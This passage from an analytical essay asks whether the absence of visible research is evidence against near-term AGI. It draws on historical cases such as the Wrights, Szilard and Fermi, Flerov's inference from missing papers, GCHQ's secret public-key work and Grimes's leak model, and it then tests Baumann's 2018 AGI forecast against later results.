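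If a drug takes 13 years to develop and 10 of those are clinical trials, AI that made discovery instant would save only about three. AI could also help to recruit patients and plan trials so that one follows another sooner, but a trial that follows people from age 65 to 80 would still take 15 years. To bring life extension soon, AI would have to produce either a biomarker that regulators trust or a treatment with an effect large enough to show quickly in a few hundred patients.

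### Forecasts that have come due

Some of the dates that longevity advocates predicted have already passed. In a 2004 article for the BBC, de Grey expected every part of his plan for repairing the damage of ageing to work in mice within ten years, and thought it might work in people ten years after that. Neither had happened by 2024. He usually made such forecasts conditional on generous funding, which he didn't get, so the failure counts more against his timetable than against the biology behind his plan.

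The Methuselah Foundation aims to "make 90 the new 50 by 2030", and Kurzweil expects escape velocity in 2029. Neither deadline has passed, but both already look unlikely to be met. Drugs spend a median of ten years in trials, so a typical drug that reaches patients in 2030 entered its first human trial around 2020, when nobody had begun a human trial of partial reprogramming.

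## Could a few people do it without a large field?

The first reply to the argument from silence is that a few people can do the decisive work. This is more plausible for AI than for medicine, because a treatment for ageing can reach patients only after large trials that anyone can look up, while a new kind of machine needs no such trials. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this reply in a 2017 essay, which argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI.

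The comparison comes from a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks that people in groups hesitate because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm gets them moving because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He allowed that there might be signs before AGI, and wondered whether AlphaGo was one, but he expected people to dispute every sign until AGI was running. So in his view, there could be good evidence in advance that doesn't settle the argument.

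His argument from history went further than his reply to Aaronson. He wrote that five years before a technology arrives, even the few scientists who are about to succeed very often still think it is decades away. He explained this by saying that a technology arrives when the best-informed people know enough to build it. Most researchers have only average knowledge, so their failure to see how to build it is weak evidence about whether anyone can.

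Tools also improve. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how old a neural network result had to be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week, even if it had once been hard for the whole field. The most common answer was five years. At that rate, a few people in the early 2030s might be able to do work that takes a large field today.

One reader, who expected AI later than Yudkowsky did, granted that a company might have a powerful AI in a secret laboratory without any trace in the literature, but objected that this "doesn't seem probabilistic enough". Missing evidence is still weak evidence of absence, as Yudkowsky's own theorem implies. It remains unclear how far ahead of everyone else the best-informed people are, and for how long, and Yudkowsky's historical cases differ widely on this.

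### Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi

*Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*, from Today in Science History, reproduces Wilbur's later confession that in 1901 he told his brother Orville "that man would not fly for fifty years". He added that he had distrusted himself and avoided predictions ever since. Few people alive knew more about flight, yet the brothers flew in December 1903, 48 years earlier than he had predicted. We have only his own word for the remark, and people do polish stories about their mistakes, but it fits Yudkowsky's claim well.

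The Fermi case is weaker. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. The figure comes from the physicist Leo Szilard's taped recollections, published as *Reminiscences* (Szilard 1968). Szilard remembered that when he raised the danger of a bomb, Fermi answered "Nuts!" and, when pressed, put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986) dates the exchange to about 1 February and presents "Nuts!" as Fermi's reply to a proposal that physicists censor themselves.

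Even if Szilard remembered the number correctly, Fermi was giving a probability, not a date, and he didn't hold to it for long. On 3 March, Szilard and a colleague tested whether splitting uranium releases neutrons, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. It took them an afternoon to find that it does. Fermi found the neutrons too, and that month he was explaining the work to the US Navy. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had said in about 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, if it was possible at all, but Yudkowsky had lost the citation.

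Yudkowsky's third physicist is Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Yudkowsky describes this as a remark about fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford also limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". He was right about those means, because physicists used far more energy to accelerate particles than they got back from the few atoms they hit.

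Szilard is a better example than Fermi or Rutherford. He thought of the chain reaction while crossing a London street in September 1933, according to If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. The historian Weart writes that for more than five years Szilard was the only person concentrating on how to release nuclear energy. He tried one element after another, and on 21 December 1938 he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work. Fission, the discovery he needed, was being made just as he gave up, and he heard about it a few weeks later.

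### Cases that people remember because the technology came

Yudkowsky concedes that people also called flight decades away when it *was* decades away. The stories of Wright and Szilard support the claim that most technologies seemed distant five years before they arrived, but they give almost no support to the different claim that a technology which seems distant has a good chance of arriving within five years.

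Another comment under the essay explains the difference with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. Similarly, if a technology has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year, a perfect forecaster will say "about fifty years" every year until it arrives. A historian will later find that the forecaster said this when the technology was five years away. But each time the forecaster says it, the chance of arrival within the next five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

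The history of atomic energy shows the same thing. In 1903 people were already claiming that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. A sceptic could have predicted every New Year's Day from 1903 to 1942 that nobody would harness the energy of the atom within five years. If we count Fermi's first chain reaction, on 2 December 1942, as harnessing it, the sceptic would have been right 35 times and wrong the five times that Yudkowsky's rule picks out.

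A fair test would list all the technologies that well-informed people once called decades away and count how many did take decades. No one seems to have made such a count. Without one, the famous cases show that a confident "not for fifty years" can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens.

### What a careful observer could have read

In 1902 the Wrights' work was obscure, but it could be found. Wilbur had supplied a short article about the 1900 glider trials to a German magazine mostly about ballooning. A French army captain, Louis Ferdinand Ferber, had read it by 1901, according to a biography at Dayton History Books. He wrote to Octave Chanute, an engineer who corresponded with the brothers, and later to the Wrights. So an observer who knew where to look could have found serious research on flight two years before the Wrights succeeded. But the article was about gliders, and it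 gave no reason to expect an engine-powered flight so soon.

Most people were much further behind. Newspapers had missed the Wrights' 1905 flights, and *Scientific American* wrote only in May 1908 that there could be "no further doubt" of their claims, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The Wrights were therefore ahead of general knowledge for more than four years after their first flight.

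News of fission reached the public within weeks. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the chemical evidence in Berlin in December 1938, and by 28 January 1939 it was on the front page of a Washington newspaper. In February a science magazine connected fission with explosives, and in May a *New York Times* writer described a bomb that would wipe out the city. Badash and colleagues conclude that no literate person in 1939 "need have been unaware" that such weapons were conceivable. Yet nuclear physicists mostly assumed that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation.

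People who thought in 1939 that a bomb was distant had seen the research but overestimated how hard the rest would be. December 1937, five years before the first chain reaction, is a better test of the argument. Although nuclear physics was a busy field, a search for serious work on a chain reaction would have found almost nothing, because only Szilard was pursuing one and he had arranged for his patent to stay secret. An observer could reasonably have concluded that a chain reaction was more than five years off, but would have been wrong.

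The Wrights designed and built their whole aeroplane themselves, but a few people only began the work that led to the atomic bomb. A handful of people discovered fission, and Szilard's test cost $2,000, but Fermi's team then built dozens of experimental reactors, and the wartime bomb project cost two billion dollars. If AGI resembles the aeroplane, outsiders may see very little before it works, but if it resembles the bomb, a small group might have the idea and a large organization would have to carry it out.

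### Byrnes's small team

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects human-level AI to arrive somewhat as the aeroplane did, with researchers replacing language models with a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one the human brain uses. His main evidence is that the brain's design must be simple enough to fit in our genome, yet it let humans invent farming, science and rockets without anyone having to modify it for each task. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet.

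| | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Computing needed to train a human-level system | About one gaming graphics card |
| Research needed to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0–30 person-years |
| Time that this takes | 0–2 years |
| Groups able to do it once the method is known | Tens of thousands |
| Wait for the new approach, from 2025 | Probably 5–25 years |

By Byrnes's account, the scenario *AI 2027* puts the research at millions of person-years. His own figure is so much lower partly because brain-like systems would learn differently from language models. Language models are useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Byrnes thinks that most of the difficulty is in getting such a system to do anything impressive, and that passing human level would then take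 little extra work.

The research in this scenario could be public. Byrnes says that the people most likely to find the new approach are testing small models and publishing their papers and code. An outsider could read all of it and still have no good way to pick out the paper that matters. The signs people usually look for, such as large budgets, striking demonstrations and products, would be missing. If he is right, we can learn almost nothing from their absence about whether superintelligence is five years away or twenty-five.

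A long reply under the essay disputes the speed. Its writer expects a weak, inefficient version of the new approach to come first. Companies would run this version on their largest computers, probably combined with language models, and it would be automating much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The writer also notes that programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill at chess and Go.

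How much warning this would give depends on how fast the approach becomes more efficient. Suppose the first useful version needs a thousand times as much computing power as the final one. The improvement takes a little over six years if researchers cut the requirement to a third each year, or three years if they cut it to a tenth. Byrnes thinks that researchers will make the easy savings while the approach still looks irrelevant, so there might be no warning period. He also can't think of anything that could hold progress back for years without preventing impressive results. The reply's answer is inefficiency, which seems reasonable, since AI companies already have the large computers that an inefficient version would need.

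### Would someone have found it already?

Byrnes considers another objection, which he associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that if a far more powerful approach to AI existed, someone would already have found it, because the prize is enormous and many capable people are looking. This is an argument from silence about ideas instead of research programmes.

He concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier. He offers wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction as exceptions. The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but nobody was spending billions of dollars to find either one.

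The chain reaction is a better example because the experts were already doing the relevant experiments. At Berkeley, Alvarez's student Philip Abelson had been bombarding uranium with neutrons when the news of fission arrived from Europe. When Niels Bohr heard the explanation, he said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Still, physicists identified the neutron only in 1932, so they had overlooked fission for less than seven years. Byrnes acknowledges that the chain reaction depended on other advances in nuclear physics, and suggests that the new approach to AI may also depend on an advance that hasn't been made yet.

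Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem that was still unsolved when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. A large reward therefore doesn't guarantee that people will find an idea quickly.

Byrnes thinks language models will help researchers find the new approach to AI only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. Other people expect the models to discover it themselves. If that happens, the laboratories with the most computing power could have a large advantage over a small team.

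### How often does progress jump?

The research group AI Impacts studied how often technologies make sudden leaps. Its researchers collected about ninety suggested examples, some by searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt jumps (AI Impacts, 2019). For each new record, they calculated how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years it actually took. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and then rose by 30 units in two years, the jump was worth 28 years. They called a jump "large" if it was worth at least a hundred years, and "robust" if it clearly broke from an established trend.

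AI Impacts (2015), a page that the group updated until 2021, gives these counts for 38 trends:

| | Worth 10 years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that produced the 14 large and robust jumps. These events include an Egyptian pyramid, two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, but these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress.

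The researchers chose trends that they expected to contain jumps, so 12 in 38, or 32%, is a loose upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a less selective list of 50 technologies and found probable "big" jumps in 12 of them. It guessed that about four, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, and said that even this might be too high.

Someone watching the right trend may also see a jump coming. The first non-stop Atlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. Aeroplanes had been improving for sixteen years by then, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range to make the trip. Grace thinks that someone following rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came with long-range missiles. Someone who tracks only today's leading AI systems might miss a rival approach that a specialist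 could see improving.

There is little evidence on AI itself. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared, though it had only two earlier years of image data to compare with. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had a large jump. Most large jumps were in features such as a ship's size. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds the arguments that AGI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

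The study didn't measure how many people were behind each jump, and at least one, the pyramid, took a large team. But it gives a rough idea of how much to allow for unforeseen breakthroughs. In the earlier worked example, finding no research lowered the probability that a technology was near from 20% to about 7%. If a near technology has an 8% chance of coming from a jump that leaves no visible trace beforehand, and the other figures stay the same, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9%. If that chance is 32%, the probability falls to 14%. Both figures allow too much for such jumps, since observers could have anticipated some of the ones in the study. Dismissing the lack of visible research altogether would require a specific reason to expect a small, sudden breakthrough in AI, such as Byrnes's argument from the brain.

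## Secret research, and silence that gives it away

Small groups can go unnoticed without trying to, but large projects can also be kept secret on purpose. The standard example is the atomic bomb, which the United States built while most of the world knew nothing about it. Yet a Soviet physicist noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that the project existed.

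### Flerov and the missing papers

In the usual account, Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that Western journals no longer printed anything about nuclear fission, inferred a secret bomb project and wrote to Stalin. The main points are right. The historian David Holloway dates the letter to April 1942, according to the physicist Rudolf Peierls's 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

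But Flerov was campaigning for a bomb before he wrote to Stalin. In December 1941, as an air force trainee, he got leave to travel to Kazan and told leading members of the Academy of Sciences that a bomb was possible. They listened with interest but made no decision. Peierls wrote that the gap in the journals made Flerov more determined. According to Boris Dyakov's 2013 history of Flerov's institute, open papers on uranium had already been missing since the middle of 1940.

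Quotations from Flerov's letters may not be exact, because the fate of the originals is still unclear, according to Dyakov. One letter reached Sergei Kaftanov, the government's commissioner for science, and another the physicist Igor Kurchatov, Flerov's former supervisor. It is less clear whether Stalin ever read the letter Flerov sent him.

In 1940 Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without anything hitting it. They reported this to the American journal *Physical Review* in June, and Flerov also noticed that no American responded. The physicist Herbert York later wrote that the lack of response helped convince the Russians that the United States had a big secret project. The bookseller Ptak notes that York was recording the view of Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov's.

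This looks like hindsight. In the summer of 1940 there was no big American project, only a government committee that had given physicists a few thousand dollars. The Soviet experts and officials in charge didn't act as though the silence had convinced them that there was one. Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes how two physicists in Kharkiv proposed a uranium bomb that October. Defence officials rejected the idea in January 1941. In April the head of the Soviet uranium commission called the use of atomic energy "a more or less distant aim", although American papers on uranium had been missing for most of a year.

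### What the spies already knew

Soviet intelligence learned of the Western work before Flerov did, and independently of him. A spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Dyakov writes that by October, Soviet intelligence had the text of a report by the MAUD Committee, the British scientists who had judged a bomb feasible. Flerov wrote to Stalin about six months later.

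In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute the Kremlin's new interest in its nuclear scientists to these secret reports. Peierls says it is not clear that Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Russians have argued bitterly over whether scientists or spies deserve more credit for the Soviet bomb. Both sides have reputations at stake. The dates suggest, though, that spies were the first to tell the government about a Western project.

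Flerov's evidence was harder to fake than an intelligence report. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the intelligence reports were probably a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. Britain could have forged a report, but it could hardly have persuaded dozens of American physicists to stop publishing as part of the deception. The journals could have served as an independent check on the spies' reports. There is no sign that anyone in the Kremlin used them that way, and the officials who consulted scientists in 1942 didn't tell the scientists about the intelligence.

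### How the physicists stopped publishing

The silence began as a private effort by Leo Szilard, who feared a German bomb. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that physicists in New York were discussing whether to leave some fission results unpublished. Joliot refused to hold back his own results. He answered in April that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work.

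His group's paper appeared on 22 April and reported that a split uranium nucleus releases about 3.5 neutrons, enough in principle for a chain reaction. Plokhy writes that German scientists met a week later to set up a "Uranium Club" to coordinate their research. Szilard's colleagues in New York published too. A voluntary ban fails if one strong group stays out, because the others then lose credit for their discoveries without keeping them secret.

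Szilard had more success in 1940. Enrico Fermi had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, a figure needed to build a graphite reactor. When Szilard asked him to withhold it, Fermi lost his temper, but gave way after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia University, took Szilard's side. In Heidelberg in January 1941, Walther Bothe measured the same quantity and got more than twice Fermi's value, probably because his graphite was impure. He had no published figure to check against, and German experiments with graphite ended. Plokhy gives another reason why the Germans chose heavy water over graphite, which is that Werner Heisenberg could not get pure graphite.

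Other physicists began to ask for advice before they published. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on how ordinary uranium might be turned into a new nuclear fuel, and Szilard advised him to keep it secret. In June two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then organized a committee under the National Research Council. Journal editors sent it papers on fission, and it asked authors to hold back the sensitive ones. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so authors could still claim priority after the war. Turner's paper came out in 1946.

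The committee had no legal power, and it started work well before the government decided to build a bomb. So when the papers first disappeared, the silence showed only that American physicists thought a bomb was possible enough to worry about. Flerov was right in April 1942 partly because the government had by then decided to build one.

### Steady silence and sudden silence

The missing fission papers were evidence of a secret project because physicists would have gone on publishing if nobody had been hiding anything. Flerov had reason to expect more papers, since Turner's January 1940 review had cited nearly a hundred from the single year since fission was discovered. His inference is still consistent with the rule that finding nothing counts against a hypothesis, because the missing papers counted against the hypothesis that nobody was hiding anything.

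If a field has never published, however, its silence hardly changes the probability that it contains a secret project, because an outsider would expect to see nothing either way. This applies to intelligence agencies and to biomedical firms that have operated in secret since they were founded. The table gives illustrative figures, assuming a 20% starting probability of a secret project.

| Observation | Chance if there is a secret project | Chance if there is none | Probability of a project afterwards |
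|---|---|---|---|
| A field that never published stays silent | 90% | 95% | 19% |
| A busy field stops publishing in peacetime | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| A busy field stops publishing in wartime | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| A busy field keeps publishing in peacetime | 40% | 95% | 10% |
| One surprising paper gets no response | 80% | 50% | 29% |

The wartime row covers the possibility that physicists stopped publishing on fission because they had moved to other war work. Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 for that reason. In the United States, the physicist I. I. Rabi turned down the post of associate director at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, because he thought radar mattered more. Someone who saw only that American papers were missing in 1942 could reasonably have attributed their absence to radar work. The timing was better evidence of secrecy, because the papers had started to disappear in mid-1940,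 about eighteen months before the United States entered the war.

Comparing subjects would also have helped. If physicists had been too busy to write, papers on cosmic rays should have dwindled along with papers on fission. A gap in fission alone would point to censorship. Accounts differ on what Flerov saw. Peierls refers to missing papers on nuclear physics in general, while Dyakov refers to uranium.

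A careful censor can avoid this kind of exposure by letting harmless papers through. Withholding Fermi's figure for carbon gave nothing away, because nobody in Germany knew the figure existed. When almost all publication stopped at once, however, a junior physicist could notice the gap from a library in a country under invasion. AI companies have gradually tightened their rules on publication, and a slow decline like this is harder to interpret than either case, because outsiders can't say when the silence began.

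### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts and protects communications, is an example of steady silence. Until the 1970s, everyone outside such agencies assumed that two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a different key for decoding it. Secure online shopping later came to depend on this method.

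James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found a practical method in 1973, based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Academics in the United States then discovered all three independently.

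| Discovery | At GCHQ | In the open | Secret lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A practical method based on factoring | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

GCHQ kept the work secret for 27 years, until December 1997, but was ahead of open research for no more than six of them. An outsider who searched the open literature in 1975 would have found a few academics working on the problem and no solution, and would have been wrong to conclude that nobody had one. The outsider could not have learned anything from GCHQ's silence, because the agency had never published its cryptography.

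The length of the lead matters more to a timeline than the secrecy does. Someone who had dated the invention from open research would have been at most six years late. An error of that size would ruin a five-year forecast but hardly affect a forty-year one. One case can't show how long secret leads usually last, though, and the lead would be longer for ideas that open researchers never rediscover.

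### How long can many people keep a secret?

GCHQ's discovery needed only a few people, but the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, employed about 130,000 at its peak. The army took charge of the project in the summer of 1942, and the public did not learn of it until 6 August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for how long such secrets last. Suppose N people know a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in any given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one of them exposes it in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the rate at which leaks occur, so the probability that the secret is out after t years is

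L(t) = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

To estimate p, he took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. Solving the formula for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
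| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories are implausible, so he made choices that favoured the conspirators. He counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency, for example, though few of them can have known about PRISM. He then used the lowest of the three rates. Applying both the lowest and the highest to projects of two sizes gives these chances of a leak:

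| People who know | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% to 7% | 0.4% to 21% |
| 10,000 | 11% to 94% | 33% to nearly 100% |

A hundred people can probably keep a secret for a decade at either rate. For 10,000 people, the range is too wide for the formula to give much guidance over three years, and over ten years the formula gives only a reason to expect a leak.

Readers found mistakes within days of publication. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that Grimes had used an equation for a constant leak rate in cases where the number of conspirators changes. As a result, his curves showed the chance that a conspiracy had already been exposed falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equation. The version above, for a constant number of people, was unaffected.

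Another reader, Martin Robbins, objected that three cases can't give a general leak rate when one case's rate is more than fifty times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defence of Grimes's conclusion about huge conspiracies, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular laboratory could keep quiet, because a low estimate of p is then no safer than a high one.

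Grimes could study only secrets that came out, which he acknowledges may make p too high. All three cases were also scandals, so insiders had a moral reason to speak. Researchers on a legitimate project have less reason to, though they may let information slip when they change jobs. The Tuskegee study was hardly secret in the usual sense, since its doctors published results in medical journals for decades.

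For very large groups, the formula's answers also depend on the unit of time, because Grimes uses the chance of a leak in one year, which can't exceed 1, as a rate. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) worked in weeks and found that a plot among nearly 890,000 drug company employees would have a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks. With the same leak rate, the yearly formula gives about three years. For a hundred people the difference is negligible.

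### A leak is not the same as exposure

The estimated chance of a leak from the Manhattan Project depends heavily on whom we count. If all 130,000 employees could have exposed it, the lowest rate gives a 71% chance of a leak within three years. But most of them didn't know what they were making. If 5,000 understood the purpose, the chance falls to 6%.

The project leaked repeatedly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed its designs to the Soviet Union. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper ran a story about a forbidden town in New Mexico and named J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge. The public still didn't learn that the United States was building an atomic bomb. Grimes assumes that one leak is enough to end a secret, but spies don't publish what they learn, and newspaper readers may not understand what they read.

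The Soviet bomb project was at least as large. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, hundreds of thousands of people, including construction workers, were at its sites in the late 1940s. At the lowest rate, a project with 200,000 people has an 89% chance of a leak within four years. Yet Holloway writes that the United States knew very little about the project's progress, and its estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb varied widely. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, earlier than the Americans had expected, and didn't announce it. President Truman made the test public three weeks later. His government had only just finished a system for detecting distant nuclear tests, and Holloway thinks the test might have stayed secret without it.

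Stalin's government could keep secrets in ways that no company can. Prisoners built much of the Soviet atomic industry, and Peierls quotes Holloway as saying that very few of them went free even after serving their sentences. Both bomb projects also had wartime or police-state control of the press. They show that governments under such conditions can hide the progress of an enormous project for three or four years, but they are poor evidence that a private company could.

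### What a large project can't easily hide

Even a project that never leaks has to get its people, materials and electricity from somewhere. The Manhattan Project left traces of each kind.

| Trace | In the Manhattan Project | Innocent explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Missing people | Well-known physicists stopped publishing and left their universities | Radar and other war work |
| Purchases | Uranium ore, and about 14,000 tons of silver borrowed from the US Treasury for magnets | Few for uranium; silver could replace scarce copper |
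| Buildings | New towns at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos | Ordinary munitions plants |
| Power | Very large supplies of electricity to Oak Ridge | Aluminium and other war industries |

The war provided an excuse for nearly everything, but in peacetime a company that hired most of the experts in one subject and built a power station beside a windowless factory would find it much harder to explain why. Observers also have to know what to look for. Plokhy writes that the Japanese government saw no threat from an enemy atomic bomb, although Japan had able nuclear physicists who could have told it which purchases and which missing names would matter.

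Small projects leave few such traces. GCHQ's three mathematicians needed no factory for their work, and nobody would have noticed if they had stopped publishing.

### How much the secrecy reply is worth

The secrecy reply holds only if the people close to success want secrecy and achieve it. In the earlier worked example, a search that found nothing lowered the probability that a technology was near from 20% to about 7%. Suppose half of the projects close to success try to hide, and the rest are as visible as before. The table shows how the result changes with the chance that hiding works.

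| Kind of project | Chance that hiding works | Chance of finding nothing if the technology is near | Probability of "near" after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 people | 90% | 56% | 17% |
| About 10,000 people at a company | 15% | 26% | 8% |
| A large government project in wartime | 60% | 44% | 14% |

The 90% is based on the low leak rates for small groups, with some allowance for discovery by other means. The 15% for a company multiplies a 50% chance of no leak over three years by a 30% chance that nobody correctly interprets its hiring, buildings and power use. The 60% is a guess based partly on the American and Soviet bomb projects. If hardly any such projects would try to hide, the figure in every row should be closer to 7%.

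Secrecy is therefore a good reply to the argument from silence if a hundred people could do the work, but a weak one if the work needs 10,000 people at a company in peacetime. People who claim that a huge secret effort exists and shows no outward signs need to explain how its funding and buildings go unnoticed.

These figures concern whether outsiders would notice that a project exists, but its progress is much easier to hide. American officials knew in 1948 that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb, and many still thought it was years away from having one.

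## AI forecasts that relied on missing signs, and what followed

In 2018 the leading AI laboratories were well known and published much of their work, but sceptics about early human-level AI pointed to results that these laboratories had not produced. Some sceptics gave probabilities or dates, which we can now compare with what happened.

### Baumann's forecast

In *Thoughts on short timelines*, Tobias Baumann, who writes about the risk of severe future suffering, responded to people who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. He put the chance at no more than 1–2%. If AGI were that close, he would have expected ground-breaking results "all the time", and he had seen nothing comparable since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. He would have been impressed, for example, by a program that trained on a single game and then played many others well.

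He expected AI to progress steadily, rather than slowly now and faster later, because the top speed of cars and the memory of computers had risen steadily once people invested heavily in them. He also thought extra money was unlikely to speed up progress by orders of magnitude, since excitement was already high and a shortage of talented researchers might be the bottleneck.

He also objected to giving AGI 10% just because nobody knows. By that reasoning, advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe and a collapse of the financial system would each get 10% too. With twenty such independent events, the chance of at least one within ten years would be 88%, which seems far too high. This is a good reason not to use 10% as a default, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 1%.

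### The signs that appeared

Another sign came from Brian, a commenter on Baumann's post, who said he would be extremely impressed by an AI that learned Atari games in about as many tries as a person needs. The program EfficientZero came close to this in 2021. It had to learn each game separately, but after two hours of play on each of 26 games, its median score was slightly above that of human testers who had practised for about as long.

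Playing unfamiliar games took longer. Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* objected that MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays 57 Atari games, couldn't play a 58th. The closest current test is ARC-AGI-3, which gives an AI new games without telling it the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. This is close to the result that Baumann described, though these models had trained on far more than one game.

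Another commenter, Matthew, first gave AGI at least a 20% chance by 2030. He predicted that within a decade AI would do high-school mathematics and write text that readers couldn't reliably tell from a journalist's. Seven months later he thought AGI was probably at least 30 years away, partly because he accepted Baumann's argument. He wrote that if AGI were near, "it would be obvious". His comment mentions a then-recent Microsoft announcement, which dates it to early 2020. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, the first language model to impress a wide public. Matthew had chosen good signs, and they began to appear a few months after he lost confidence in his forecast.

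Baumann's expectation of smooth progress has held up better. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 tests of AI. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024 and two to three times as fast after that. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and cautioned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

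But smooth progress can still be fast. The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Until mid-2024, this doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of more than 140,000 in ten years. To conclude that AGI was distant, Baumann also had to show that progress was slow, and his evidence for that was two quiet years.

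### Judging the 1–2%

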